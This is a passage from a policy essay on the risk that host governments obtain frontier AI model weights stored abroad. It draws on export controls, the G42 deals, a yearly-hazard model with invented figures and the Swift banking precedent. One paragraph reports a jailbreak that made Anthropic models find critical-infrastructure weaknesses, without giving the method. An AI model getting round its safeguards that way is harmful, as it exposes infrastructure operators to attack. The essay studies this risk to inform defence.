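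| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No advanced chips, unless the department approves the company |

The list includes Amazon, which runs Claude in many countries, but not Anthropic. The rule covers chips, servers and related technology, with no mention of model weights.

The Commerce Department justifies easing export controls for the UAE by pointing to the two countries' alliance. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) cites the UAE's status as a major defence partner, its support in the war with Iran and its commitment to prevent the diversion of American technology. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic investment with investment in American data centres. The rule adds that the UAE has built up its own export control system, and that an American export control officer works there with the local authorities.

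The critics at Just Security reply that Washington gave away its influence for very little. They found no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its ties to China or Russia. They argue that the change also removes the limits on remote Chinese use, which the licences imposed. They warn that weights may become harder to protect, since the American government now has "less visibility, legal authority, and freedom of maneuver in the Gulf". They also note that President Trump's family has financial ties to G42's royal owner.

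The critics seem right that the licence conditions were useful. When each shipment needed approval, officials could ask questions about a site and hold back the next batch if they disliked the answers. But the critics are a little too pessimistic about the leverage that remains. G42's approval expires automatically in April 2027, and the company will have to apply for another unless it has become American by then. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be mostly American-owned, which would give Washington a different kind of leverage over it.

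The rule now lets Emirati government agencies buy the best American chips without a licence, which makes a stolen copy of the weights more useful. It doesn't give the UAE any new legal power over weights.

### The June 2026 order and locally hired staff

A home government can also act against particular models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order suspending foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the department had received a report of a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, that could make them identify weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Anthropic disputed the concern but complied with the order.

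Apart from the loss of service, the order is a problem for someone approving a region because most of the staff in another country are foreign nationals.

American export rules treat letting a foreign national see controlled technology as an export to that person's home country, even if it happens in California. This is called a deemed export. A similar rule applies abroad, so an Indian engineer who reads controlled technology in Jakarta may need permission for India as well as Indonesia. Baker McKenzie had not seen the June order but expected it to rest partly on these rules, and advised companies to find out which of their employees could keep working under such an order.

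If the US government issued a similar order about access to a model's weights, guards and electricians could keep working, because they can't read the weights. Every local administrator would have to lose access the same day. A region with remote American administrators could keep running, if the order still allowed it to serve anyone. A sovereign cloud that hires only EU citizens would have almost nobody left who could lawfully maintain the model.

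The July rule for the UAE shows that nationality can be an awkward basis for granting access. It makes some controlled technology available to UAE nationals at approved organisations. But most people who work in the UAE come from other countries, and Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent studied there. If weights became controlled, an operator in Abu Dhabi might need to check the nationality of everyone with a login.

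Encryption helps with part of this, because American rules generally don't count storing technology abroad as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end and out of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Handing over the key does count if that lets someone read the contents. The exemption fits an encrypted backup, but it doesn't obviously cover a serving machine, which has to decrypt the weights. Limiting staff access would still help here too, since a region where no local employee has a key or a login would have the least to change after an order.

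### Whether an export ban helps a company refuse

If a host government orders a company to hand over model weights, the company could reply that its home government has made doing so a crime. There seems to be no public case of an AI developer making this argument, but banks and manufacturers have made similar arguments about records for decades.

American courts have reached mixed results when foreign law forbids a company from handing over evidence. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a company shouldn't lose its case outright for failing to produce records if it had tried in good faith and Swiss criminal law prevented it. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Court held that a French law against handing over evidence didn't stop American judges from ordering companies to do so. Judges weigh the foreign law against American interests.

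The Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, lost that argument in the 1980s. An American court fined it $25,000 a day, $1.825 million in total, for being slow to produce records from the Cayman Islands, where secrecy law restricted their release. If France banned the export of a French developer's weights, and an American court ordered the company to produce a copy in Virginia, the company could be in the same position with far more at stake.

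A ban takes the decision away from the company, so a host gains less by threatening executives who cannot lawfully comply. It also turns a dispute between a government and a company into one between two governments. A host that wants to stay on good terms with Washington might then drop the demand, much as Britain narrowed its first order to Apple under American pressure.

Both advantages depend on the home government learning of the host's demand. If a host secretly orders a local operator to copy the weights, the US government has no chance to object. A locally owned operator may also care little about American law. An employee whom the police have threatened with immediate imprisonment will worry more about that than about prosecution in another country. Breaking American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, which worsens the employee's position but does not restrain the host's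 officials.

A developer can refuse a host government's request on export-control grounds only if a ban exists. The United States doesn't seem to have enforced any general licence requirement for weights since May 2025, so an American developer has few such grounds when a friendly host asks for them. A new control wouldn't necessarily help in the UAE. If weights fell under the exception that now covers the UAE's agencies, those agencies could lawfully receive them, and the developer couldn't cite export law to refuse.

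On balance, an export ban helps somewhat in countries where courts and diplomacy already restrain the government. Elsewhere, it mostly forces the company to choose which country's law to break. Being unable to comply is safer, because a manager who has no access to a key doesn't face that choice.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Companies can also get commitments from each other, backed by governments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials had worried about G42's Chinese links, and G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The two companies announced a binding agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances on security and responsible use.

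The text of Microsoft's agreement with G42 doesn't seem to be public. Reuters reported in May 2024, after interviewing Microsoft president Brad Smith, that a later phase of the partnership could involve sending model weights to the UAE. One idea for protecting them was to keep the weights and chips in a separate part of the data centre with restricted entry. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

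This contract is more concrete than most of what governments have offered because it has a named counterparty, a penalty and a forum outside the host country. Such a contract can also outlast a change in export policy, so the July 2026 rule may not have ended it.

Protecting weights from the host requires promises from the host government, though, and as Microsoft described the deal, the companies gave assurances to the governments. Those assurances don't bind the UAE's security services to leave the machines alone. A London tribunal could award Microsoft money after G42 let someone copy a model, but only if Microsoft found out.

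### The San Francisco Declaration

The newest commitment comes from Pax Silica, a group of governments that the United States launched in December 2025 to protect the supply chains behind AI. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, counts seven founding countries and 25 signatories by August 2026. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the group is non-binding and unfocused, but considers it the best initiative of its kind.

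On 15 November 2026 ten of the governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

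The San Francisco Declaration describes two kinds of asset to protect, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The first is sensitive technology, including software and knowledge, whose "theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors" could bring military or intelligence advantages. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and digital systems. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of their national policies against undue access to either, and propose five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

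Model weights fit the declaration's description of sensitive technology quite well, though reports of the text don't mention them by name. But the signatories were thinking of outsiders, and of China in particular, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026). If the British or Indian government lawfully orders an operator to hand over a model, no hostile actor has acquired it and the transfer isn't illicit. The declaration usefully commits the host to help keep thieves out, but it doesn't limit the host's own legal powers.

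It also doesn't help a developer choose between hosts, because Australia, Britain, India, the UAE and the United States all signed it, even though their laws on access are very different.

Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the declaration does not specify how governments will carry out the commitments or what money they have set aside. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 countries have signed under the same initiative, supports investment in data centres and trusted models, both open and closed, but contains no promise to protect weights. The working group on security would be a sensible place to propose one.

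### Terms worth asking for

A developer negotiating a large region could ask for more than any of these documents provides. The agreement should name weights and decryption keys, because a promise about "customer data" leaves room for dispute over whose data they are. It should also bind the intelligence services, because the ministry seeking the investment is usually keen to promise whatever a company wants but may have no authority over those services.

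The agreement should also require the host to notify the home government of any demand for weights. Local staff who receive a secret order would then have someone they could lawfully tell. This is the term a security service is most likely to refuse, so a developer should find out early whether the host will agree to it.

The company can also ask for a clause that makes it lawful to erase the weights when officials arrive to seize them. Without one, wiping the machines may be a crime, and an employee who does so under the company's emergency plan could go to jail. In the United States, destroying property to stop officials from seizing it can bring up to five years in prison.

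The best time to ask for these commitments is before the developer has built anything, while governments are still competing for the investment, though some will refuse even then. A developer that can't get these terms can rely only on the safeguards it builds into its own systems.

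## Estimating whether a new country is a distinct threat or one more copy

A new region carries some risk even if the developer keeps the keys abroad, limits what local staff can reach and negotiates promises. The developer has to judge how much of that risk comes from the country itself.

### Three tests

A country is a distinct threat to the weights if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

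1. Does someone gain access who didn't have it before?
2. Could they get past the controls the developer already has?
3. Is the country hazard (the yearly rate of loss from being in the country at all) large beside the site hazard (the rate that one more site adds anywhere)?

Hosting weights in a new country adds a distinct threat if it gives someone power over the weights that they didn't already have. That is usually the host government. The developer's home government doesn't count, because it already has power over headquarters. A foreign intelligence service that can already hack the developer counts only for what it can newly do on its own soil, such as jailing a technician or sending in an inspector. The answer therefore depends on whose weights they are. Using a data center in Virginia gives a new government power over a French company's weights, but not over an American company's.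 If the French company already rents machines from an American cloud provider, however, the US government already had some power over its weights.

The second question needs care because the people who design controls often have a thief other than the host government in mind. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), for example, assumes that an attacker completely controls the server running the model and wants to pass the weights to an accomplice outside, but also that nobody physically steals the device holding the model. This defence could work perfectly and a host government could still carry off the machine. A reviewer should write down, next to each control, whom it is supposed to stop.

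The third question needs numbers, or at least a way of arranging guesses.

### A model with a term for the country

In some models of theft, location doesn't matter. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) considers a model split into stages that run on many people's computers, with *R* replicas of each stage. If an attacker has a chance *p* of controlling any one replica at each step, the chance of having captured a given stage after *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*RT*). Doubling the number of replicas raises the risk as much as doubling the time. The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every replica and that the chances are independent.

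This is the "one more copy" view in its purest form. To allow for the possibility that some places are worse than others, the model needs another term:

*P* = 1 − exp(−(*s* + *λN* + Σ*μ*))

*P* is the chance of losing the weights in a year. The shared hazard *s* covers causes common to the whole fleet, such as stolen central credentials. The site hazard *λ* applies to each of the *N* sites. The country hazard *μ* applies once to each foreign country that hosts at least one site, and Σ*μ* is the sum over those countries. Each hazard is a yearly rate, and the exponential converts the total rate into a probability that can't exceed 100%. When the total rate is small, the probability is nearly equal to it.

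The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has 20 sites, all at home, with *s* = 2% and *λ* = 0.05%.

| Fleet | Total hazard | Yearly chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 home sites | 3.00% | 2.96% |
| One more home site | 3.05% | 3.00% |
| Instead, a first site in a country where *μ* = 0.02% | 3.07% | 3.02% |
| Instead, a first site in a country where *μ* = 1% | 4.05% | 3.97% |
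| A second site in that last country | 4.10% | 4.02% |

The country with *μ* = 0.02% is one more copy for practical purposes, because its country hazard is less than half the site hazard. The country with *μ* = 1% is a distinct threat, because opening there adds as much hazard as 21 more sites at home. A second site in the same country adds only about 0.05 percentage points, so once the developer has accepted the country's risk, the decision about further sites depends mostly on guards and technicians. If the countries are equally hazardous, a developer who needs ten foreign sites takes less risk by putting them in three countries than in ten.

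A difference of one percentage point a year adds up. If the rates stay constant for ten years, the chance of losing the weights during that time is about 26% with the home sites alone and about 33% after adding one site in the riskier country.

*μ* can be treated as how often the host government tries to obtain the weights, multiplied by its chance of succeeding. If a government would try about once in twenty years and has a 20% chance of success, *μ* is 1% a year. If better controls cut the chance of success to 0.4%, *μ* falls to 0.02%. The same country can therefore be a distinct threat if a local operator holds the keys, but one more copy if the administrators are remote. The developer can do a lot to lower the chance of success, but it can affect how often the government tries mainly by choosing which model to host.

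### Where the assumptions fail

The model adds up country hazards as if governments acted separately, but some work together. Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared signals intelligence for decades, though whether they would share a stolen commercial model is unknown. Suppose two countries each have *μ* = 1% and would pass on whatever they got. If "loss" means that either of them has the weights, their hazards still add up as long as each might try independently. But if they would agree on one operation and run it wherever was easiest, the second country adds little. Adding one site in each country to the 20 home sites gives a 4.97% yearly chance of loss if the hazards are separate, and 4.02% if they are a single hazard.

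The operator causes a similar problem, because if a Chinese company runs machines in Jakarta, both the Chinese and Indonesian governments have power over the site, even if the developer has no site in China. Adding up *μ* over governments with power over a site would therefore be more accurate than adding it up over host countries. If one cloud company runs every region, its home government is already in the total, and another region with the same company adds only the new host government. The company's staff and central systems also belong in *s*, because a thief who compromised them could reach every country at once.

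Counting *μ* only once assumes that a second site gives the host government no new opportunities. This is roughly accurate for a law or a court order, but less accurate for recruitment, because each site has its own technicians. If local conditions raised *λ* from 0.05% to 0.3% in the riskier country, a second site there would add about 0.29 percentage points instead of 0.05. A developer mainly worried about staff being recruited should therefore keep reviewing sites even in countries it has already accepted.

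The shared hazard matters most. Suppose *s* is 50% because a strong attacker can already get into the developer's central systems. The chance of loss is then about 40% a year even with no region abroad. A first site in the riskier country adds 0.63 percentage points instead of 1.01, because in many of the years when the host would take the weights, someone else would take them anyway. The same money would do far more good if spent on central security.

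That shouldn't be reassuring, though, because the formula includes only the first theft. If the host takes weights that another government already has, the host may be the one that uses them to attack a hospital or sells them on. A developer that cares who holds a copy should count the host's hazard almost in full, however bad its own security is elsewhere.

As the developer improves central security, its choice of countries accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk. With *s* at 0.2% instead of 2%, the home fleet has a 1.19% yearly chance of loss, and adding the riskier country nearly doubles it to 2.22%.

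### What an empty record can show

Counting losses gives limited information about *μ*, because there is no confirmed public theft of a model's weights.

Suppose developers had kept closed models in 30 foreign countries for three years each, or 90 country-years in total. If every country had the same annual hazard *μ*, the chance of seeing no loss caused by a host would be exp(−90*μ*). This chance falls to 5% when *μ* is about 3.3%, so with no such losses, 3.3% a year would be the 95% upper bound on *μ*. That record would not rule out a *μ* of 1%, the hazard of the country that worried the developer in the example.

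Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 country-years without a loss, and 0.02% would take about 15,000, which is more than any developer can wait for.

A clean record is still some evidence that *μ* is low. It would occur 98% of the time if *μ* were 0.02% and 41% of the time if *μ* were 1%, so it favours the lower figure by about 2.4 to 1. That would slightly shift the opinion of someone who began undecided.

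But the calculation assumes that every loss becomes known, which secret orders are meant to prevent. If only one loss in ten came to light, the upper bound would rise to 33% a year, and the clean record would favour the lower figure by only about 1.1 to 1.

Averaging also hides the risk in the countries that matter. Most of those 90 country-years would probably come from places like Ireland and Japan, where developers were willing to host. If only five came from countries with a powerful security service and weak courts, the bound for that group would be 60% a year, even if every loss became public.

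### Published estimates and rankings

There doesn't seem to be any published estimate of how likely a particular host government is to take model weights. The estimates that exist are about theft in general.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written to support the AI 2027 scenario, reports that security professionals polled at AI security workshops strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. If that meant a 90% chance over five years, the yearly hazard would be about 46%, close to the 50% used above to represent a badly exposed fleet. Dean also assumes that about 0.5% of the employees with access to a leading American developer's most sensitive secrets are working for an adversary, rising to 1% in 2026. The 0.5% figure roughly matches the share of spies among the most important people on the Manhattan Project.

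These are informed guesses, and people who attend AI security workshops may be more worried than most. But if the guesses are even roughly right, they support a large *s*. The theft in Dean's scenario is a Chinese operation against an American company, and it doesn't require the company to have a region in China.

Forecasting sites occasionally estimate probabilities for a single incident. Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% chance that someone will confirm before 2027 that the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, involved the theft of OpenAI weights. The chance that a theft happened could be well above the chance that someone confirms it, and the forecast does not concern host governments.

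Published country rankings are a possible substitute, but they disagree. The World Justice Project, which scores countries on the rule of law, ranked the UAE well above India in 2024. Freedom House, which scores political rights and civil liberties, rated India partly free and the UAE not free in 2025. Countries score higher on the rule-of-law index for low corruption and safe streets, neither of which would restrain a security service. The index's sub-score for limits on government power is closer to what a developer needs to know.

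An EU finding that a country protects personal data adequately is also a mild sign in its favour, since the European Commission looks at government access before making one. Such a finding isn't enough on its own, as the EU's highest court has struck down two for the United States. It also can't help a developer choose between India and the UAE, because neither had one in 2025.

The US government's ratings of the local threat of spying, which help determine its rules for secure rooms abroad, come closest to the ranking needed here, but the government doesn't publish them. Brookings plans to publish a framework for comparing jurisdictions, probably by about May 2027. The framework focuses on American national security, so a French or Japanese developer would have to redo the ranking with the United States on the list.

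These proxies all describe what a government is like, but none measures how much it wants a frontier model. A small, well-governed country with no AI programme and few chips would have little use for the weights, and a ranking won't show that. A reasonable first screen would combine a score for limits on government power with a judgement about motive, then sort countries into only two or three groups, since finer distinctions would imply more precision than these inputs support.

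### Swift's American data centre

The best evidence that a country can be a distinct threat comes from banking. Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In the early 2000s it kept a complete copy of these messages in the United States, and the US government used that copy for years before the public found out.

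The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006), by the EU's privacy regulators, reports that Swift handled about 12 million messages a day and kept each for 124 days at two centres, one in the EU and one in the United States. The centres mirrored each other so that customers could recover lost data. A payment between two European banks therefore left a record in the United States even though no American was involved.

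After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began sending Swift's American centre administrative subpoenas, which an official can issue without going to a judge. They covered transactions that might relate to terrorism, over periods of one to several weeks, including payments within Europe as well as those to and from the United States. Swift transferred the data into a "black box" that the American government owned, and Treasury staff searched it there. By November 2006 Swift had received and complied with 64 subpoenas.

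The programme ran for more than four years before newspapers revealed it in June 2006. The Belgian privacy regulator then accused Swift of a "hidden, systematic, massive and long-term violation" of European principles. *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Belgium's prime minister saw the company as caught between American and European law, and that his government wouldn't take legal action to stop the transfers.

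Swift (2006) replied that it had "no option under US law but to comply". It had taken legal advice, concluded that a court challenge would probably fail, and negotiated limits on the searches instead. It thought it would have lost those limits if it had sued. It also said that the contract clauses and corporate rules the regulator recommended, even if they had been available, wouldn't have stopped the Treasury from reaching data in the United States. The same point applies directly to model weights.

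After a longer review, the Belgian regulator changed its position and decided in December 2008 that Swift complied with Belgian law and had been obliged to obey lawful American subpoenas, according to Swift (2008). By then the company had decided to move the data.

### What happened when the copies moved

In February 2007 members of the European Parliament called on Swift to stop mirroring European data in the United States, or to move its second site out of American jurisdiction. That year Swift announced that it would store messages between European banks only in Europe. DatacenterDynamics put the cost at €150 million for a new centre in Switzerland and a control facility in Hong Kong. Besides addressing privacy concerns, Swift wanted more capacity, better resilience and a stronger commercial position.

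American access depended heavily on where the data was, and the programme's supporters knew it. Jean-Louis Bruguière, a former French anti-terrorism judge appointed by the EU to check on the Treasury's conduct, warned that the move might "seriously compromise" the programme, according to Agence Europe's *Moving SWIFT to Switzerland creates a problem* (2009). His review had found that the Treasury was keeping its promises about how it used the data.

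The new system started on 1 January 2010. The EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)316* (2010) confirms that a significant volume of the data the Treasury used to receive was no longer stored in the United States, and that the Treasury couldn't get it. The European Parliament's *EU/USA agreement* (2010) describes how the prospect of losing access had led Washington to ask for a treaty.

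The United States and the European Union signed an interim agreement in November 2009, but the European Parliament rejected it in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196 (Hunton, *European Parliament rejects the SWIFT agreement*). European diplomats told World Finance that the United States could instead approach Switzerland and the Netherlands, which now had the servers. The United States now had to ask other governments for data it used to demand from a company.

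A revised agreement took effect on 1 August 2010, seven months after the data moved. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2017) describes how American requests now go through Europol, the EU's police agency, and how European overseers watch the searches. European governments also came to value the results. Between March 2014 and December 2015, the Treasury gave EU countries and Europol 8,998 leads at their request.

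The United States can still subpoena some of Swift's data. Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* states that the American centre must obey subpoenas for the data it holds. Swift's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a message between a European and an American customer goes to all three centres, in the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States.

### How far the Swift case applies to weights

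This is about as close to an experiment as the subject offers, because the company, the government and the type of data stayed the same while the location changed. The government lost access to much of the data until it negotiated a new route. The American centre passed all three tests. It gave the Treasury access that it hadn't had, contracts and security didn't prevent that access, and one site was enough to expose payments worldwide. A second American centre holding the same messages would have given the Treasury almost no additional access, so it makes sense to count a country hazard once.

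The case also shows that an absence of known demands can be badly misleading. Someone counting known demands in 2005 would have found none, although the Treasury had been sending subpoenas for over three years. Swift had mirrored its messages in the United States since its early days, apparently without any demand on this scale before 2001. The country hazard was small for about two decades and then jumped after a single event. Because *μ* is constant in the model above, a developer's estimate is likely to go out of date after a war, an attack or a change of government, probably faster than the developer can move a data centre.

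The Swift case shows that the mechanism exists, but not how often a host would use it to obtain model weights. Investigators commonly subpoena payment records, whereas no government is known to have demanded a commercial model's weights. The Treasury also had an unusually strong reason to act.

Moving servers does less to protect weights than it did to protect Swift's messages. Those messages expired after 124 days and new ones arrived constantly, so moving the system protected future payments even though the Treasury kept its old data. A model stays the same for months, and Jain and colleagues point out that serving relies on long-lived copies that don't change across millions of requests. A host needs to copy the weights only once, and moving the servers afterwards doesn't protect that model.

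Some unresolved evidence also supports the other side. *European data protection authorities investigate bank data security* (2013) records that in November 2013 Dutch and Belgian regulators began looking into media reports that American security services had gained direct access to Swift's data outside the agreement. If those reports were right, moving the data had removed the Treasury's easy legal route but had not stopped a stronger agency from breaking in, which would make this a case of high shared hazard.

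### Where a new country is only one more copy

A new country most plausibly adds just one more copy when its government would gain little from the weights, could lose a court case over them, and has no local operator to pressure. For an American developer, regions in Germany, Japan or the Netherlands probably fit, if administrators outside the host country hold the logins and the keys. Such a government could still try to take the weights, but it would have to break its own law or win a legal fight, and it would risk a dispute with the US government over something it could mostly get by buying access to the model.

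Britain and Australia are harder to classify because both have strong laws that let the government secretly compel companies to provide technical help. For an American developer, they still seem closer to one more copy than to a distinct threat, since both governments depend on American intelligence and Britain has already narrowed one demand under American pressure. A Chinese developer should consider both closer to a distinct threat.

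The same answer holds for models that aren't worth much to a thief. The clearest case is an old model with an open-weight equivalent. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests another case, in which developers stop spending more on training and use 100 times as much computing power to answer requests. A thief would then save only the training cost and would still have to pay to run the model. The essay estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about fourfold a year, so the thief's saving would shrink quickly.

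That reasoning works for a competitor that wants to serve millions of customers. It is much less convincing for a security service, which might run a stolen model on a few hundred machines to look for software flaws. The reasoning also depends on training costs levelling off, so a developer shouldn't assume that its newest model is safe just because it is expensive to run.

A developer with poor central security should probably treat a new country as one more copy for now, but only when deciding where to spend money next. If a state can already take the weights from headquarters, refusing to host them in Abu Dhabi won't keep them secret.

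### Where the country is a threat of its own

China is the clearest example of a distinct threat for an American or European developer, because its law does little to restrain the security agencies and the state has a strong interest in frontier models. The United States would pose a similar threat to a Chinese developer, and perhaps to a French one whose model the US government regarded as a security problem. American courts would give the French company some protection, but Swift's lawyers didn't think the courts would protect Swift enough.

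The Gulf states are harder to judge. The UAE has an ambitious AI programme, opaque security laws and, since July, easier access to American chips, and its national security adviser controls a leading operator. But the UAE has also staked a great deal on being a trusted place to host AI, and has much more of that business to lose than China does. If it were caught copying a customer's model, it could lose far more than it would gain from one generation of weights, which will be out of date in a year or two.

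This is a reason to lower the estimate for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but only if there is a fair chance of getting caught, and there may not be when a local operator holds the keys. The Gulf states should therefore count as distinct threats when a state-linked company runs the machines, and as doubtful cases when the developer's usual cloud provider runs them. India also seems to be a doubtful case, because its courts are independent but officials can use section 69 without asking a judge.

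*μ* depends on the model as much as the country, and should be highest for a newly released model that is far ahead of any open model, especially one that is good at finding security flaws. Unreleased models are even more valuable. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that stolen internal models built to automate AI research could help China reach lasting technological parity. An inference region for customers doesn't need these models, so a developer can keep them out of every foreign country.

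### Choosing without a reliable figure

A developer that can't estimate *μ* can instead calculate how low it must be for a new region to be worth opening. Suppose, again with invented figures, that losing the weights would cost $5 billion and that the region would earn $30 million a year in profit. In the example fleet, that profit exceeds the expected loss from opening the region only if *μ* is below about 0.57% a year. The expected loss is about $3 million a year at *μ* = 0.02% and about $51 million a year at *μ* = 1%.

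The reviewers then only have to agree on whether the country falls above or below 0.57%, which is easier than agreeing on a number. The public record can't settle even that, because it is compatible with anything up to 3.3% and probably more. They have to judge by who could order whom, who holds the keys and how much the host wants the model.

The $5 billion should include harm to people outside the company, which the company has a strong incentive to leave out. If a thief used the weights to attack power grids, most of the damage would fall on people who had no say in where the servers were located.

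Choosing a different AI model to host can matter more than refining the estimate. If the developer hosts an older model whose loss would cost $200 million, the expected loss in the riskier country falls from $51 million a year to about $2 million. Even with lower sales, that region could be worth opening while the dispute about *μ* continues.
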